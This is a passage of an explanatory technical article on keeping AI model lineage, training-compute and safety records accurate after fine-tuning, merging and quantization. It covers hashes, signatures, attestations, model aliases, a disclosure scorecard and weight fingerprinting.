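# Keeping AI model provenance, training-compute and safety records accurate after fine-tuning

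## What the records describe and what fine-tuning changes

Records about an AI model cover its origin, the amount of computation used to train it, and its safety test results. They may be in a *model card*, a document that the developer publishes with the model; in a *registry*, a system that lists model versions and holds or links to their records; or in filings with a regulator. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model. It changes the model but not its records, which continue to describe the earlier model unless a person or program updates them.

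### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that software multiplies and adds to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, has about eight billion of them. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, worked from a copy stored in a single 14.96 GiB file, or about two bytes per weight. The official download is a folder containing four weight files, some configuration files, a licence, a use policy and a README, according to a listing in the documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. On most model-sharing sites, the README is the model card. Because it is a separate text file, anyone with access to the folder can replace the weights without changing it.

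Training sets a model's weights. A program runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses enormous amounts of text, while fine-tuning starts from the weights of an already trained model and usually needs far less text.

The starting model is the *base model*. A *derived model* is any model made by changing or combining existing ones. People often derive further models from derived models. A model's *lineage* is its chain of parents and the method used at each step. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these chains for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One family, which began with an IBM model, had 146 derived models over five generations.

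### How people make derived models

In full fine-tuning, the training program can change every weight. The usual form is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. The output is a complete new set of weight files with the same size and layout as the old set. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after supervised fine-tuning and found only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged.

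Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Training again produces complete weight files, but they resemble the old ones much more closely. Mukherjee and colleagues, who count DPO as reinforcement learning, found that 68.5 to 96% of weights were unchanged.

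Part of that resemblance comes from storage, because model files usually hold 16-bit numbers and rounding removes very small changes. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) repeated a published DPO run at higher precision and then rounded the result to 16 bits. About 48% of the stored values were identical to the starting ones.

A model's behaviour can change substantially even when fine-tuning changes few weights or changes them only slightly. In the released models that Shiromani measured, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by about 15% of their overall magnitude, while DPO and reinforcement learning changed them by roughly 0.1% or less. Yet the DPO updates shifted the models' next-word predictions about 400 to 23,000 times as much as random changes of the same size would have, compared with about five times for supervised fine-tuning. Comparing two weight files can therefore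 show that somebody changed a model, but the amount of change is a poor guide to which old test results still hold.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base model's files unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), where the rank *r* is small. The model then computes with *W* + *sBA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In an example from Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, the adapter's weights take up 146 MB.

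An adapter does nothing without its base model. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the documentation for a common adapter library, describes a small configuration file that names the base model and has a field for its exact revision. That field is empty in both the LoRA and non-LoRA examples it prints, so neither file identifies which version of the base model was used. A developer can also merge the adapter into the base weights, which produces an ordinary full-size model. Hugging Face warns that nobody can then separate the two. The merged model no longer needs the adapter's configuration file, so its model card may be the only place that names the base model.

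Model merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, without further training. In the simplest case, each new weight is the average of the corresponding weights in two parent models. Merging works best when the parents descend from the same base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls this shared starting point the most important condition for merging. Most methods also require the same architecture and the same arrangement of weights in the files, according to *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026). The output is one full-size set of files with at least two parents. Merging takes little computing power, and the popular tool mergekit can run without a graphics processor.

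Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. In one common 4-bit format, the quantization program stores one scale *s* for each group of 32 weights and replaces each weight with a whole number *q* between −8 and 7. When the model runs, it uses *s* × *q* in place of the original weight. The program writes the quantized model to a new file and keeps the old one.

The effect on test results is uneven. Kurt reduced the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 77% with the smallest of three 3-bit formats. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3, but its score on a common-sense test fell only from 72.5 to 71.9. With the largest of the 3-bit formats, the model scored slightly higher than the original on following instructions.

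Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is a derived model in a looser sense than usual, because it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. It may also have its own base model, in which case it inherits weights from one model and behavior from another. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls undisclosed distillation "hidden heritage". A user of such a model cannot tell whether its refusal habits, for example, came from another company's system.

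### The records, their authors and their readers

Three kinds of record matter here.

- A lineage record names a model's parents and the method that connects them.
- A training-compute record gives the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.
- A safety record contains the evaluations, known limits and mitigations that somebody has documented for the model.

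Developers write most of this material, increasingly with the help of software. On Hugging Face, a model card has a free-text part and a block of structured fields, one of which names the base model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, many libraries fill in fields during upload, and the site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. The site has no category for distilled models.

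Companies that host other developers' models add their own listings and change notices. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined seven such hosts and found that the main gaps concerned changes made in deployment, such as quantization. Regulators mostly receive records and decide what the records must contain. Training compute matters to them because the law uses it to set thresholds. Chae and colleagues cite thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's frontier AI law.

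*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) lists hospitals, schools and public agencies, as well as regulators, among the readers of these records. These institutions seldom have the means to repeat a developer's tests. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters identical details for two patients into an AI system, one before an update and one after it, and receives two different diagnoses. The doctor needs to know that the system changed, and how, before deciding which diagnosis to trust.

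Documentation also gets shorter as models become further removed from the original. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. Around 30% of derived models had cards containing wording such as "automatically generated". A short card can still be correct, and length is only a rough sign of the care that went into it.

### Four questions about accuracy

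Whether a record is accurate depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the record point to the right model?
2. Were its statements true when somebody made them?
3. Are they still true?
4. Is anything missing?

It is hard to tell from a name alone whether a record describes the right model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the underlying model several times. Its changelog recorded at least one of these upgrades, but a test report that cites only "deepseek-chat" does not identify which version the tester used. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that serve their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one described in the safety documents.

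A model card can be wrong from the day it is published. Thinking Machines' upload tool generates a card for each new model. If the folder already contains a README, however, the tool keeps the old file and logs a warning. A developer who reuses a folder and overlooks the warning will publish the new weights with the previous model's card.

Other statements are true at first but later stop being true of the model in use. *Record drift* is a growing mismatch between a record and the model it is meant to describe. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine learning systems, describes a similar problem as "code–document drift" and links it to documents written by hand after development ends. Drift can also occur while the version name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes product drift, in which providers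 retire or replace models on announced dates, from version drift, in which a provider may change how it serves an unchanged model without giving a date.

Records often omit information even when everything they state is correct. Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a model card, but only 75.2% had any safety-specific fields. A less obvious omission is how results vary across training runs. Companies often rerun a published fine-tuning recipe on their own data, and some runs turn out badly. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) surveyed the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models and found that only three included results from more than one training run, and none gave the probability that a run would fail.

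### Example – Larkfield changes a model and keeps its name

Larkfield, a fictional company that sells software to insurers, runs a fictional open model called Alder-8B. The model has eight billion weights, and Larkfield's customers access it under the name "alder-8b". Larkfield's registry links that name to the original developer's model card, which lists a training compute of 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, several benchmark scores and the share of harmful requests the model refused in testing.

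Larkfield then fine-tunes Alder-8B on old claims letters. It averages the result with Alder-8B-Med, a version that another developer had fine-tuned on medical text and published with a five-line card. It quantizes the merged model to 4 bits. Finally, it puts the new file on its server and keeps the name "alder-8b" so that customers don't have to change their software. Keeping the name takes one setting in vLLM, a common program for serving models, because the name customers see is separate from the location of the weights.

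Every statement on the old card is still true of Alder-8B, but the name in the registry now points to a different model. For that model, the card's entries divide as follows.

| Entry | Status for the new model | What Larkfield has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of weights | Still true | Keep the entry |
| Alder-8B's pretraining data and compute | Still true as facts about the base model | Keep them, labelled as the base model's |
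| File size, number format and hash (a short code computed from the file) | Can be recalculated | Read them from the new file |
| Total training compute | Can be recalculated if the figures exist | Add both fine-tuning runs, including the other developer's |
| Parents and methods | Incomplete | Add Alder-8B-Med, the merge and the quantization |
| Licence and permitted uses | Uncertain | Check the terms of both parents |
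| Benchmark scores | Unknown | Run new tests |
| Refusal rate and known limits | Unknown, since fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour | Run new tests |
| Filters that run outside the model | True only if they are still switched on | Check the server, then test the filters with the new model |

Which entries Larkfield can recalculate depends on what records people kept. It can get the compute for the claims-letter run from its own training logs. For the medical run it has only a five-line card, and if the other developer never recorded a compute figure, the total compute will have to be an estimate.

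Larkfield has to test the new model rather than calculate its results from earlier ones. It cannot average the two parents' refusal rates as it averaged their weights, and Kurt's mixed results give no reason to subtract a standard amount for quantization. If Larkfield tests the merged model before compressing it, the results will be sound but will apply to a file that no customer will use. Hugging Face advises developers to publish quantized versions in a separate repository, link them to the base model and document the differences in performance. For Larkfield, that would mean a new name, a new card and a second round of tests on the compressed file.

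## Tying a record to the exact model it describes

A name such as "alder-8b" does not tie a record to one set of weights, so the record's author has to identify the files themselves. The usual method is to hash each file, sign the list of hashes, and attach signed statements about how the files were made or tested.

### How a hash identifies a file

A cryptographic hash function is a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on an identical file gets the same code.

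Any change to a file, however small, typically changes about 128 of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 hash. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit when stored on a computer, but their hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with a given hash, and guessing would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. If the hash in a record matches the hash of a downloaded file, the reader can safely assume that the record refers to that file.

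Any fine-tune that writes new weights therefore produces an unrelated hash. Reinforcement learning left up to 96% of weights unchanged in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. In an eight-billion-weight model, that still leaves 320 million changed weights, and changing a single weight is enough to change the hash. Comparing the two hashes shows that the files differ, but not by how much or whether one model descends from the other. Testing for descent requires comparing the weights or the models' outputs.

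Two files can also contain the same model but have different hashes, because saving identical weights in another file format changes the bytes and therefore the hash. A mismatch shows that the record's author had a different file, but the model in it may or may not behave differently.

Most models consist of several files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a single manifest that lists every file with its hash. A hash of the manifest can then identify the whole model. A fine-tuned model's manifest may share a few lines with its parent's, because fine-tuning often leaves the tokenizer (the file that defines how to split text into pieces) unchanged. This overlap is weak evidence of descent, since unrelated models can use the same tokenizer.

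### How a signature adds who vouches for it

Someone who can replace the weights on a website can often replace the hash next to them too. A digital signature guards against this. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the manifest to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered manifest.

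Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a free tool that uses the format, sets out the process:

1. The signer's software hashes every file in the model's folder.
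2. It writes the file paths and hashes into a statement and signs it.
3. It saves the statement and signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature.
5. It then hashes the files on the recipient's own disk and compares them with the signed list. Verification fails if they do not match.

The recipient also has to decide whose signature to accept, since a valid signature from a stranger shows only that the stranger signed the files. The tool has default settings for signing but none for verifying, because no default signer would suit everyone.

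Private keys can leak, so Sigstore instead lets a signer log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receive a short-lived certificate. It also records each signing in a public log that can be added to but not edited. Developers can watch the log for signatures made in their name without their knowledge.

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs models automatically during upload. Signing at upload is convenient for developers, but the signature cannot show that the uploaded file is the one that training produced.

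Fine-tuning or quantizing a model produces new files that fail verification against the original signature, so CoSAI calls for a new signature on every derived model. It also recommends verifying files just before loading them. If Larkfield's server did this and still checked for the original developer's signature, it would report an error the first time someone tried to serve the 4-bit file as "alder-8b". NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025.

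### How an attestation links inputs, process and output

A bare signature on a file does not show whether the signer was confirming authorship, fitness for some purpose, or something else. According to SLSA, an industry specification for documenting how software was built, the signer and the person checking the signature must agree on its meaning separately. An *attestation* removes that need by including the meaning in the signed text.

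The format that SLSA recommends comes from in-toto, an open framework for such statements. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files by hash (digest), and a predicate, which contains the information about them. File names are optional, and software matches files "purely by digest". An attestation therefore still applies if Larkfield renames the file, but not if it changes the weights and keeps the name.

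CoSAI divides the possible claims about a model into three types:

- An integrity claim gives the model's hash.
- A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model.
- A property claim gives some other fact about the model, such as a benchmark score.

Every claim includes the identity of whoever makes it. An outside tester can add a property claim about a published model without the developer's involvement, because both can compute the same hash.

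For provenance, version 1.2 of SLSA has fields for the output files, the type of process, the settings that a user supplied, the input files and the platform that ran the process. Its authors had ordinary software in mind, but the fields suit model development reasonably well. Attestations for Larkfield's model could look like this:

| Step | Output, identified by hash | Inputs, identified by hash | Process |
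|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Claims-letter model | Alder-8B, the claims letters | Training script and settings |
| Merging | Merged model | Claims-letter model, Alder-8B-Med | Averaging, with equal shares |
| Quantization | 4-bit file | Merged model | Tool version and 4-bit format |

An auditor would start with the hash of the 4-bit file, find the attestation that lists it as an output, and repeat with the hash of each input. One branch leads back to Alder-8B, but the other stops at Alder-8B-Med because its developer signed no attestation. Larkfield can hash the medical model it downloaded, which identifies the file it used but doesn't show how the developer made it.

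The chain can also have gaps that an auditor cannot see. Level 3, the highest build level in SLSA, requires a complete list of user-supplied settings but only a "best effort" list of input files. A validly signed provenance record could therefore leave out a parent model and still meet the specification.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that developers rarely cryptographically bind claims about training and release to the files they describe. They propose a gate that would check attestations before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. Version 1.1.1 of the Sigstore tool signs only the list of hashes, though its developers plan to add model card information. A separate project generates SLSA provenance for models.

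Some newer formats show whether information has been left out. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project for publishing records of training data. A developer lists each dataset and its share of the training text, and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed so that readers can tell an empty list from a withheld one.

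### Why an adapter needs two hashes

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's hash, but a LoRA adapter leaves the base model's files unchanged. The base model's hash will still match even though the running model includes an adapter that may have changed its answers. Someone who checks only that hash could wrongly conclude that the original safety results still apply.

The adapter's hash is not enough either, because it identifies only the small matrices *A* and *B* in *W* + *sBA*, not the base weights *W*. The same adapter applied to a newer revision of the base gives a different model. A complete record needs the hashes of the base files, the adapter's weights, and the adapter's configuration file, which determines the scaling factor *s*.

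*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines the base and adapter in one digest, which its system computes at startup and reuses for every answer. A change to either part changes the digest. Separate hashes of the base and adapter show when two fine-tuned models share a base, so there is little reason not to record them alongside the combined digest. On servers that keep one base model in memory and switch adapters between requests, each combination needs its own record.

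### Snapshots and aliases

Customers of a hosted model never receive its files, so they cannot hash them. They have only the name that their software sends with each request. That name may be a *snapshot*, which refers to one fixed version, or an *alias*, which the company can point at different snapshots over time.

The name deepseek-chat was an alias. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten upgrades to the model behind it between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025. The upgrade of 24 March 2025 raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

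DeepSeek twice changed the model behind the replacement name, deepseek-v4-flash, although its version number makes it look like a snapshot. On 31 July 2026, the company switched the name to a new model with the same architecture and size but different post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining). In September it retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture and can process images.

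Other developers' model names also don't reliably show whether they refer to a fixed version. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that undated names like claude-sonnet-4-6 move to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall describe the naming correctly in one passage but give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in another. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. In May 2026, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and its programming interface (API) without renaming it.

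A tester should therefore record the snapshot name if one exists, the date of the test, and any version information the API returns. If only an alias is available, the date may be enough. For example, readers can use DeepSeek's log to work out which release deepseek-chat pointed to on most days, if the company logged every change.

### The weights and the system around them

A hosted model's answers depend on more than its weights. The provider usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. It may also run filters that block some requests or answers, and routing software that chooses which model responds. The provider also decides how many bits to use for each weight. Changing any of these can alter the answers without a new model name, and only a change in the number of bits stored per weight would alter the hash of the weights.

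In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Differences between hosts can also change a model's behavior. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to GPT-5 models by default, and that OpenAI's own API does not apply those filters. They also found that Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the format. A refusal rate measured on one of these services may not hold on another.

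Secure hardware can be used to identify the whole system. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a measurement of what they loaded there, which is known as remote attestation. The hardware signs these attestations, whereas a person, company or build platform signs the ones in SLSA.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a system for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. The hardware measures the weights, the software that runs them, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings. An outside verifier compares the result with a list of approved hashes that the agency signed and published in advance. Changing one word of the prompt template would cause a mismatch.

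A similar method can connect a safety test to later answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's secure servers. The protocol has three stages:

1. The model's developer can quantize it inside the secure environment. The hardware signs a statement that links the original model's hash to the compressed model's hash.
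2. The auditor's test code and data run against the model in the secure environment. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and data to the result.
3. A user sends a prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

The first stage gives direct evidence that one model descends from the other, which a pair of hashes alone cannot do, but it does not show that test results for one apply to the other. The protocol allows a company to audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, with the signed link as evidence that the audit is a fair approximation. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiments, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on a graphics processor. The two set-ups also differed in how much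 text the model could take in at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on secure graphics processors to cost as little as five times the ordinary price. Users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

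Customers of large cloud services cannot yet get this evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google and Amazon both sell secure computing but do not offer it for requests to models hosted on Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that hardware checks linking training, evaluation and deployment were one to four years away. It left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

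### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, examines how much evidence companies now give the public. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. Three of the hosts belong to large cloud companies: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. The other four are Fireworks AI, Groq, Replicate and Together AI.

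The scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, plus four for hosts only. One person scored every company, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a source and a quotation. A co-author then audited the evidence without rescoring the companies. The researchers searched again for a counterexample on any question where every company scored zero.

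The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. These totals are a loose guide to whether a safety evaluation matches the model on offer, and the individual answers are more useful, because the totals also include points for things like the notice a company gives before retiring a model.

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
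|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A fixed snapshot name for the model in its safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to its evaluation | 0 |

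Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a safety document, only partly ties its results to the released model. Anthropic reports that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those scores may be a sensible upper bound on risk, but they do not all describe the model that customers use.

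OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers, however, could request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to show which dated snapshot had produced the scores. Researchers raised a related problem in *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, where they asked for a dated version of gpt-5-main so that the model would not change after they published results. They did not need to see its system prompt.

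Naming the snapshot in the system card would have solved only part of the problem. The company supplies the name in an API response, and outsiders cannot check it against the weights, system prompt and filters in use. They could test the model's behaviour instead, but the terms of service of six of the nine companies prohibit or may discourage benchmarking.

Replicate came closest to a solution. It identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the tester can verify that the model served later is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. This slightly overstates what a tester with only API access can do, because they see the hash Replicate reports but cannot recompute it from the files. Replicate still shows that a host can offer fixed, hash-identified versions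 commercially.

The zeros in the table are stronger evidence than the average score, because a single counterexample would have overturned them and the researchers looked for one. Only one person did the scoring, so it is hard to know how much another rater's totals would differ. Meta's API was also partly restricted during the study. All the scores measure what companies disclose, and a company with a low score may still keep good records internally.

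### Why a correctly signed record can still be false

Signature checks can establish who made a statement, which file it refers to, and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it is true. SLSA lists trust in the producer among the things it does not cover. Nierbeck and Goodyear likewise write that Sourcelume is meant to let other people check a developer's claims and does not itself judge whether they are true.

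CoSAI's proposed remedy for a false claim is to trust the signer less. This gives regular publishers a reason to be careful, but somebody has to discover the error first. It is a weaker deterrent for a developer who publishes one model under a new account.

A signed record can also become outdated. If users find a new way around a model's safeguards, the signature on its old list of known limits remains valid. The developer can sign a corrected list, but a recipient who has only the old one will see that its signature is valid and have no sign that a newer version exists.

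Suppose Larkfield signs a record for its 4-bit file with the correct hash. An employee copies the training compute from the Alder-8B card, so the figure leaves out both fine-tuning runs. The employee then enters a refusal rate that Larkfield measured on the merged model before compressing it. A customer who checks the signature and the hash will find nothing wrong. A hardware attestation of the safety test would expose the refusal-rate error, because it would contain the merged model's hash instead of the 4-bit file's. The customer would need records of the training runs to find the compute error.

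## Lineage records and how to check them against the weights

Most lineage records rely on what the uploader reported about the model. Signed attestations can link a model to its parents step by step, but few developers publish them. The weights provide separate evidence because a fine-tuned or merged model usually keeps measurable traces of the models it came from.

### How uploaders declare a parent

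Hugging Face model cards name a model's parent in a structured field called base_model, which takes a list for merges. Software can fill in this field, or uploaders can do it by hand, and they can override the type of relation that Hugging Face infers. Other people can propose an entry later. For example, nielsr, who works for Hugging Face, proposed one in *Add metadata and improve model card* for a model whose card had no base_model entry. Hugging Face does not check whether entries are true.

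The base_model field is used for every kind of derived model. In *Add base_model*, a discussion opened by julien-c, a user suggested a separate name such as "original_model", because merges already used base_model for their parents. Hugging Face replied that it had chosen one field for fine-tunes, merges and quantized versions.

This makes the field too coarse for a model like Larkfield's, which was fine-tuned, merged and then quantized. If Larkfield has not published the intermediate models, it can list only Alder-8B and Alder-8B-Med, with a single relation such as "merge", and the record would omit the claims-letter fine-tune. The field also identifies a repository rather than a specific version of its files, so a later update to Alder-8B would make the entry ambiguous.

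### How often the parent is missing or wrong

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 568,496 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (29.6%) had a base_model entry. Only 7.1% named a training dataset.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, also found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. They propose a "Model Atlas", a map with a point for each model and an arrow from each parent to its child. Over 60% of this map is unknown, mainly because uploaders often give no parent. Later writers have shortened this to "over 60% of models document no parent", which is true but understates the share, since the paper's own count puts it above 70%.

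A blank field can mean either that the developer trained the model from random weights or that the uploader didn't list the parent. None of these counts separates the two cases, so about 70% is an upper limit on the share of models with an undeclared parent.

Estimates of how many models have no card also differ. Horwitz and colleagues give over 60% in some places and over 50% in another, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, which leaves 33% without one. The 60% figure probably comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which the Atlas paper cites for it. Of the about 800,000 models in that study, around 36% had no card and roughly another 24% had a card with no useful information about the model's origin, which adds up to 60%.

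The remaining cards often named only the first model in the family, not the immediate parent. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent. That is at most about one in five of all the models studied. A reader of such a card might learn that a model descends from Llama without learning that two other developers had fine-tuned it in between.

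A correct entry can also stop working when somebody deletes the parent model. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models they identified were no longer on the site. One of them, runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5, left 3,038 broken references. If those cards had included hashes, an auditor could have confirmed that a surviving copy was the right file. The researchers also found that some quantized models weren't labeled as quantized and some ordinary models were, so they recommend checking the number format in the file rather than relying on the label.

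### What changes between a parent and its child

Lineage matters partly because a derived model can inherit obligations. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent–child links and found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones or ones that require derived works to stay open.

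Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, and neither contains those terms. A changed licence is a good reason to check for a breach, though the parent model's developer may have given separate permission. The full terms may be hard to find. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined the files of 6,664 models and found no licence file for 93.4% of them.

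A child model's card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's. Wording that marks a card as automatically generated becomes more common in fine-tunes and adapters, but not in merges or quantized models. Laufer and colleagues infer that this wording comes from the software libraries people use for fine-tuning.

Even a short card may name the parent in its text. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, measured how often this happens in HuggingBench, a benchmark built from a December 2024 copy of Hugging Face's data. One task is to identify the parent in 2,055 test cases, 94% of them fine-tunes. The benchmark's files leave out the structured fields at the top of each card, including base_model. Podstawski wrote a simple program that picks out model names from the remaining text and ranks them in order of appearance. The correct parent was among those names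 in 54.3% of cases, and was nearly always the first.

A more elaborate method, which uses only the network of links between models, ranked the correct parent first in 44.2% of cases. Combining it with the card text worked better than either method alone, and raised the network method's score from 0.549 to 0.831 on a scale where 1 means the correct parent always comes first and a second place counts as one half.

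The 54.3% figure covers only models whose uploaders declared a parent, so it does not measure the accuracy of model cards in general. A match shows only that two statements on the same page agree. If an uploader names the wrong parent in both places, the program will count a success.

The same audit found that correct lineage data can become wrong when copied. Three of HuggingBench's four supporting networks numbered the models differently from the main files, so software that matched them by number attached facts about an unrelated web app to the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. Each set of files passed 34 checks, such as whether the numbers were unique and valid, but comparing names exposed the mistake within seconds. A registry that imports lineage from another system should therefore match models by full name or hash, not by row number.

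### How weights reveal a parent

A *fingerprint* is a set of measurements of a model's weights or outputs used to test whether the model descends from another. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint changes only a little when the model changes. Three common measurements use the weights.

The first method uses layer-by-layer statistics. A language model is a stack of layers, each with several weight matrices. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) took four matrices from each layer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in a text. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, which measures how widely the weights are spread. A model with 48 layers gives four lists of 48 numbers. They rescaled each list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the correlation between matching lists from two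 models. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method lengthens the shorter list by filling in values between the existing ones.

Cosine similarity compares the weights one by one. If **a** and **b** are lists of the weights in two models, then

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching weights, and the bottom is the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. Identical models score 1, while models trained from separate random starts score close to 0 because the positive and negative products largely cancel out.

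Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They don't depend on the order of the rows or columns, so they remain comparable when ordinary file conversion changes that order. For example, converting a Llama-type model to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, rearranges the rows of some attention matrices (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). This would lower the cosine similarity unless the software reversed it first, but it wouldn't change the singular values.

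All three measurements survive ordinary fine-tuning because it moves the weights only a short distance from where they started. If the weights change by about 15%, as in Shiromani's supervised fine-tunes, and the changes are unrelated to the starting values, the cosine similarity between parent and child is

1 / √(1 + 0.15²) ≈ 0.989.

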